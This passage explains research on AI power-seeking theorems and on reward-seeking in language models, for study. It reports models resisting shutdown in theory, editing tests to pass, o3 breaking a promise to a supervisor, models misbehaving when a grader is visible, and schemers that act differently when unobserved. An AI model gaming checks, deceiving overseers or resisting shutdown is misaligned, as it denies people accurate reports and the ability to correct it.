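This part of the argument is semi-formal and makes strong assumptions about training. The algorithm has to discover the relevant outcomes and reliably learn to reach the more valuable one. But a key in the first room may be much easier to find than a sword several rooms away, and a learner with a limited training budget might then settle on the key whichever item was worth more. The argument requires only that different rewards in training lead to different behaviour, not that the trained agent wants reward.

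Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many tasks. They wrote in 2022 that agents of the time posed no danger of resisting shutdown, because those agents could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to do so.

### What the designer can change

A designer therefore can't remove the tendency to seek power just by replacing a maximiser with another rule that depends only on expected utilities. Satisficers have this tendency, and so do quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, though a base distribution taken from the actions of cautious people could remove it.

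Making the agent impossible to redirect would also remove the tendency, if its fixed behaviour was safe. But $V(A(g))$ in the two-level problem would then be the same for every $g$, so the designer couldn't improve the result by choosing a different objective.

A more useful agent would respond to the objective when choosing between harmless tasks, but would not resist shutdown under any objective. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such an agent is not retargetable from shutdown to outcomes that require avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that an agent is less worrying if changing its parameter changes its immediate actions but not the final outcome, though they expect such an agent to be less useful too.

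### Counting objectives and predicting them

In these theorems, "most" means most members of an orbit, with every member counted equally. A maximiser has a one-in-three chance of choosing the ghost if all six orders are equally likely. If the designer gives a fruit the highest utility 99 times in 100, the chance is one in 100. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

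Counting can also make bad behaviour look more likely just because there are more ways to behave badly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There are two ways to assign these values to the two acts, and one favours robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 possible assignments favour a crime. Yet this person is hardly more likely to become a criminal, because people don't acquire their values by random reshuffling.

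Turner later rejected this kind of inference. In his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he had predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. But in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his papers on power-seeking as examples.

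His memo repeats a comparison with neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums. Almost all the functions that fit those sums give wrong answers to most others, so counting functions would suggest that the network fails on new sums, but in practice such networks generalise. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that leading proponents of counting arguments never meant to count functions. One alternative is to count the settings of a network's internal parameters that produce each kind of behaviour. Turner replies that nobody understands those settings well enough to do this.

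This doesn't affect the proofs, which are only about how many objectives favour each set. But it means a designer needs separate evidence about which objectives an agent is likely to have.

### Dividing up the outcomes

The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the ghost comes in four colours and we treat death by each colour of ghost as a separate outcome, so that there are four deaths and two fruits. If all six outcomes have different utilities, a maximiser prefers some form of death in 480 of the 720 possible ways to rank them, or two thirds, even though the game is otherwise the same.

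Thorstad makes this objection with an imaginary place called Dreamland. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, and so treat it much like ordinary shutdown. But anyone who replies this way must give up the assumption that rewards can be freely reassigned between states, and the original argument about shutdown also depends on that assumption.

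Turner and Tadepalli's framework is compatible with this reply, because the permutations must produce parameters that the model allows. If no plausible objective distinguishes between ghosts by colour, we can leave out the orders that do. The designer then has to know something about which objectives are plausible before counting the orders.

Their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge includes a similar case. Suppose the player dies unless its first move is to climb down a ladder. If the parameter assigns rewards to the five possible first moves, most orders favour one of the four fatal moves. But most orders favour climbing down if the parameter assigns rewards to much later outcomes, because nearly all of those require the player to be alive.

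### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that are consistent with an agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function as its goal and behaves optimally for that goal during training. Several goals can meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that runs there may have learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random.

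The agent then encounters a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. During training, it never visited any of the states it can now reach, so swapping their rewards leaves the goal compatible with training. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it may be able to collect another state's reward repeatedly.

Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and another state gives 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in that state forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, so the agent prefers to shut down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 100 and shutdown only 0.5. Each state the agent can keep revisiting provides another such swap. If there are $n$ of these states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when $n$ is 9. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives enough weight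 to the future.

Krakovna and Kramar's result answers the objection that the original count ignores training, but it still turns a count into a probability by assuming that the learned goal is chosen at random from those compatible with training. They list this among the assumptions they would like later work to relax. The result also requires training to reveal nothing about the rewards of new states. That is unlikely if goals depend on recognisable features, because an agent that learned to value coins would also value them in levels it had never seen. Their agent also acts optimally for the goal it has learned, so the result doesn't cover the other decision rules that Turner and Tadepalli consider.

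### From keeping options open to taking control

*Instrumental convergence* is the wider claim that survival, resources and power are useful for so many goals that most capable agents will pursue them. Thorstad argues that something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money helps with many goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity must show that agents would want power enough to accept that result.

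Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. An agent that avoids shutdown may have a harmless goal, or one that benefits people.

Other philosophers question different parts of the claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires tend to preserve those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.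 If they are right, a rational agent need not resist a designer who wants to change its objective. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the dangerous form of the claim.

Tarsney defends part of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He considers expected-utility maximisers whose utility functions are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same probability distributions over outcomes and some additional ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position. This supports a tendency towards survival, provided that a living agent can produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

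But many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between the power to rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, and the power to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 does better by ruling out the tenth, which gives an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 does better by making that outcome more likely, which gives 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no ranking of every position by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

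The problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since that would help it achieve nearly any goal. In a world of many competing agents, seeking power may be risky and may rule out things the agent values, so Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less about how such agents behave.

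## Language models whose goals differ from the reward

A designer can't determine which objective a trained agent has by counting objectives. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, knowing the reward isn't enough either. Training makes well-rewarded answers more common, but several different motives can lead to the same answers.

A model that writes software might earn a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Its goal may be to help the user, to please whatever grades it, or just to make failing tests pass. If the tests check what the user asked for, all three goals produce the same code and the same reward. But the designer's utility also depends on what the model does later, when the tests may be wrong or missing.

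### Reward as a training signal

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. The bird that planned its search for worms did pursue reward, because it chose its actions by the reward it expected. A language model need not do any such calculation. In a simple policy-gradient method, the model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$:

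$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

$R$ is the reward, $b$ is a typical reward for comparison, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The reward enters only as a multiplier that sets how much more or less likely the update makes that answer. The model doesn't have to observe the reward, predict it or have it as a goal. Training tends to strengthen whatever way of thinking the model used when it wrote a good answer, whether it was thinking about the tests or about the user.

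A large reward therefore has no effect on a model that never obtains it. Suppose honest code earns 1 and tampering with the test results would earn 100, but the model tampers only once in a billion attempts. In a million attempts, it would tamper 0.001 times on average, so training would almost certainly have no tampering to reinforce. An expected-utility maximiser whose objective is the reward would tamper at the first opportunity.

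This argument shows that a model can earn high rewards without seeking them, but not that it will. *Physics of RL*, a post about toy models of training, gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a good action for every training task and never represents reward at all. The post also notes that reasoning about reward has already emerged in real training runs. Language models also read about AI training in their pretraining text, so they can think about graders from the start.

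### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* in December 2025 to predict which motives training will produce. It treats training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, the internal computations that drive a model's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. The model draws this as a causal graph, whose main path is roughly

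$$\text{pattern} \to \text{actions} \to \text{task results} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term effects}.$$

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still affects what the model does once people are using it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives, which differ in where their goals lie on this path:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment itself, or something just before it, such as reward.
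- *Schemers* want a long-term effect, and seek influence because it would help them achieve it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives aimed at earlier points, such as passing tests or flattering users.

In the software example, they might behave as follows.

| Motive | Tests check the right thing | Tests have a flaw that pays | No grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Solves the task | Solves the task and may earn less | Solves the task |
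| Fitness-seeker | Solves the task | Exploits the flaw | Hard to predict; may act as if graded |
| Schemer | Solves the task | Exploits the flaw | Pursues its long-term goal when it safely can |
| Kludge | Solves the task | Exploits the flaw if one of its drives fits | Follows its habits |

The last three can all earn as much reward as possible, so reward alone does not determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity might. A fitness-seeker or schemer has one goal that applies to every task, so training may strengthen that goal more often than a habit useful in only a few. But a schemer must also keep checking that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. That check is never useful during training, so training might remove it and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker. These are guesses about how neural networks learn, and Redwood Research considers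 it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

Fitness-seekers also differ in how easily developers can notice them. In an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers may then not deploy it, while a model that wants to be deployed should behave well. If developers train against models that fail the test, they may end up with models that want deployment, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer is honest.

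Knowing a model's motive for reward hacking helps to predict what it will do as it becomes more capable. A reward-seeking model might find entirely new ways to control its reward, while a model acting on a mixture of habits formed in training probably would not.

The main criticism of the behavioural selection model is that it leaves out reflection. A language model that thinks about its own goals may revise them, and one of the paper's authors has since accepted that this could be the dominant cause of AI motives. Human motives come from culture as well as natural selection, and the motives of AI systems may likewise change during deployment as they gain memory and communicate with each other. Another problem is that the behavioural selection model does not predict which of several equally fit motives training will produce, so a designer needs other evidence.

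### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way to get such evidence is to make the grader and the developers disagree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what models believed. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what different authorities prefer. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

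In one comparison, a copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents had to cover both authorities, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure of reward-seeking is

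$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Log odds make it possible to compare habits that are already very common or very rare with those in between.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first used it on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four coding tests. The researchers think this is partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

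They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Comparing three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities, with EU law as the fourth, required 36 retrained copies of each version. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained. The size of the increase varied, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests.

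Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
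|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents. The main change was therefore that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might wrongly conclude that the model valued honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

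The evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Retraining a model on documents may also change more than the intended beliefs. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to detect an effect in a new model may be due to the documents.

This makes the first replication attempt hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on that model.

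Reward-seeking can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but did no worse than ordinary Claude on safety tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things if they told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, so a safety test without these cues would have missed the problem.

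### How traits spread during training

Reward-seeking is one of many traits that can become more common during training even though the designer never asked for them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how fast this happens. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows a trait, such as flattery. Let $P_t(x,y)$ be the probability of that prompt and answer after $t$ updates. The average level of the trait is

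$$T_t = \sum_{x,y} P_t(x,y)\,s(x,y).$$

Write $\omega = P_{t+1}/P_t$ for the factor by which an update changes the probability of an answer. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$ under $P_t$ is 1. Therefore

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = E[\omega s] - E[s] = E[\omega s] - E[\omega]\,E[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is part of the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. A trait spreads if the answers that show it become more likely, whether or not the trait is the reason. The full equation has a second term for traits measured inside the model, because an update may change the same answer's trait score.

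Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted this change. The designer never aimed to teach the model to follow hints, but when it couldn't do the sum, following the hint was more likely to give the right answer than guessing among the four options.

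A simple case shows how the reward enters. Suppose each update changes the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average, so that $\omega = 1 + \eta\,(R - \bar R)$ for some small $\eta$. If a share $p$ of answers have the trait, and their average reward is $R_1$ compared with $R_0$ for the rest, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,(R_1 - R_0).$$

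Biologists call this kind of growth *replicator dynamics*. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for the strategies that language models use on problems with checkable answers. Its version also allows an update on one prompt to change what the model does on another.

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives common traits an early advantage. With the same difference in reward, a trait in 10% of answers gains about nine times as much per update as one in 1% of answers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect and uses it to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. A trait that never appears cannot spread, so *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should try to influence which motives a model explores.

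### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

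The equation for $p$ above can illustrate why. Under it, each small update raises the log-odds of the trait by $\eta\,(R_1 - R_0)$. Suppose a model has a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, that earns 0.8 on any task. It uses this strategy 1% of the time at first, and any change in how often it does so carries over to every task. Otherwise it relies on skills specific to each environment, which earn 0.5 at first. Each update in an environment closes 1% of the remaining gap between what these skills earn there and a perfect score of 1. The designer runs 1,000 updates in total, with $\eta = 0.02$, and divides them equally between environments.

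| Number of environments | Updates in each | Reward from specific skills at the end | Final use of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.82 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.55 | 72% |

With one environment, the specific skills overtake the general strategy after about 90 updates, and training then makes the general strategy rarer. With 100 environments, the model never trains on any one of them long enough for this to happen, so the general strategy keeps its advantage.

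*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a more detailed model, in which reward-seeking can also improve with practice. Reward-seeking can come to dominate because it earns more reward at first or because it improves faster. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. This result doesn't depend on a fixed amount of training, because each simulated model is trained until it stops changing.

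Both calculations assume that the general strategy carries over well between tasks and the specific skills don't. *Physics of RL* also assumes that learning the ordinary skills for a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic. In the comments, one reader suggests counting the extra reasoning as a disadvantage of reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that still needs the ordinary skills gains little from it. Arithmetic, an example raised in the discussion, also works across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training may favour general strategies without favouring reward-seeking in particular. Sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it can compete well if graders reward it reliably.

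### Choosing the reward

The most direct thing a designer can change is the reward. If the tests have no flaws to exploit, a model that just solves the task earns as much reward as one that looks for exploits. But fixing the tests doesn't remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards still gets full marks. Redwood Research recommends keeping some high-quality checks out of training so that developers can still use them to detect reward hacking.

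In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called for a field devoted to reward function design. He argued that researchers know a lot about how agents learn from rewards but little about which rewards would make a powerful agent care about people. He sees human social instincts as evidence that such rewards exist. If the behavioural selection model is right, a theory of reward design would probably also have to cover the rest of training, because the same reward can fit several motives.

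A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of the reward signal, threaten to kill the user for not exercising, or suggest helpful routines. The post's author replies that even the helpful assistant could be a reward-seeker, if it were asking itself what a good grader would want. The commenter answers that this conflates whether the agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it can change. Any combination is possible, so a theory of reward design would have to predict both.

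Adding a penalty for misconduct may not be enough to prevent it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider an agent that uses fixed weights to trade off completing a task against following a rule. As the task becomes more valuable, the agent's probability of breaking the rule approaches 1, even in situations where people would never approve. A strict prohibition avoids this, but it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong.

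They compare this with an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each choice. In their model, all copies of an agent face the same situation, and only those that make the rewarded choice survive. If completing the task is the rewarded choice 80% of the time, copies that always complete it die out the first time it isn't. If a share $q$ of the copies complete the task, the population's long-run growth depends on $0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.8$. Each copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always completed the task, so this kind of selection doesn't produce reward maximisers. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages rewards over many answers and would favour always completing the task, so the result applies more naturally when developers keep or discard whole models.

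Brennan and colleagues also find that later training on tasks alone gradually undoes what the agent learned from people, though more experience with people slows this. A designer who trains a model to behave well and then trains it heavily on coding should therefore check its behaviour again.

### Choosing the tasks

The arithmetic experiment shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The reward was always for correct answers, so the designer could raise or lower the average reward for following hints just by changing how often the hints were right. To discourage an unwanted trait, a designer can include tasks on which the trait leads to bad answers.

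Training tasks can also encourage traits the designer wants. OpenAI built realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure, in areas including health, law and engineering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, mixing a small share of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning improved results on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Training on the health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking.

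These results suggest that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread between tasks. They don't show which motive is responsible, because a reward-seeker that had learned that graders like honesty would also do better on honesty benchmarks. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the trained model could help show whether it is a reward-seeker.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Designers can also change the instructions a model receives during training. In *inoculation prompting*, they request an unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model shows it less when the request is removed.

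Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers teaches a model both habits. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without that instruction. Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Their training prompts asked for such code.

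MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning at Anthropic. The models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also behaved badly in unrelated safety tests. Changing one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks.

One explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. If a model shows a trait in 1% of answers and training raises this to 99%, the log-odds rise by about 9.2, and some of that change may carry over to other situations. If the instruction alone already brings the trait to 99%, there is little pressure for training to make it part of the model's ordinary behaviour. Redwood Research adds that inoculation can help well-meaning motives compete with reward-seeking, because when the prompt permits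 cheating, a model that simply follows instructions can get as much reward as one that seeks it.

The technique doesn't fix the flawed tasks, and the model still learns how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy, citing Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that such methods can leave misbehaviour that appears only when particular cues are present. A designer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training instructions.
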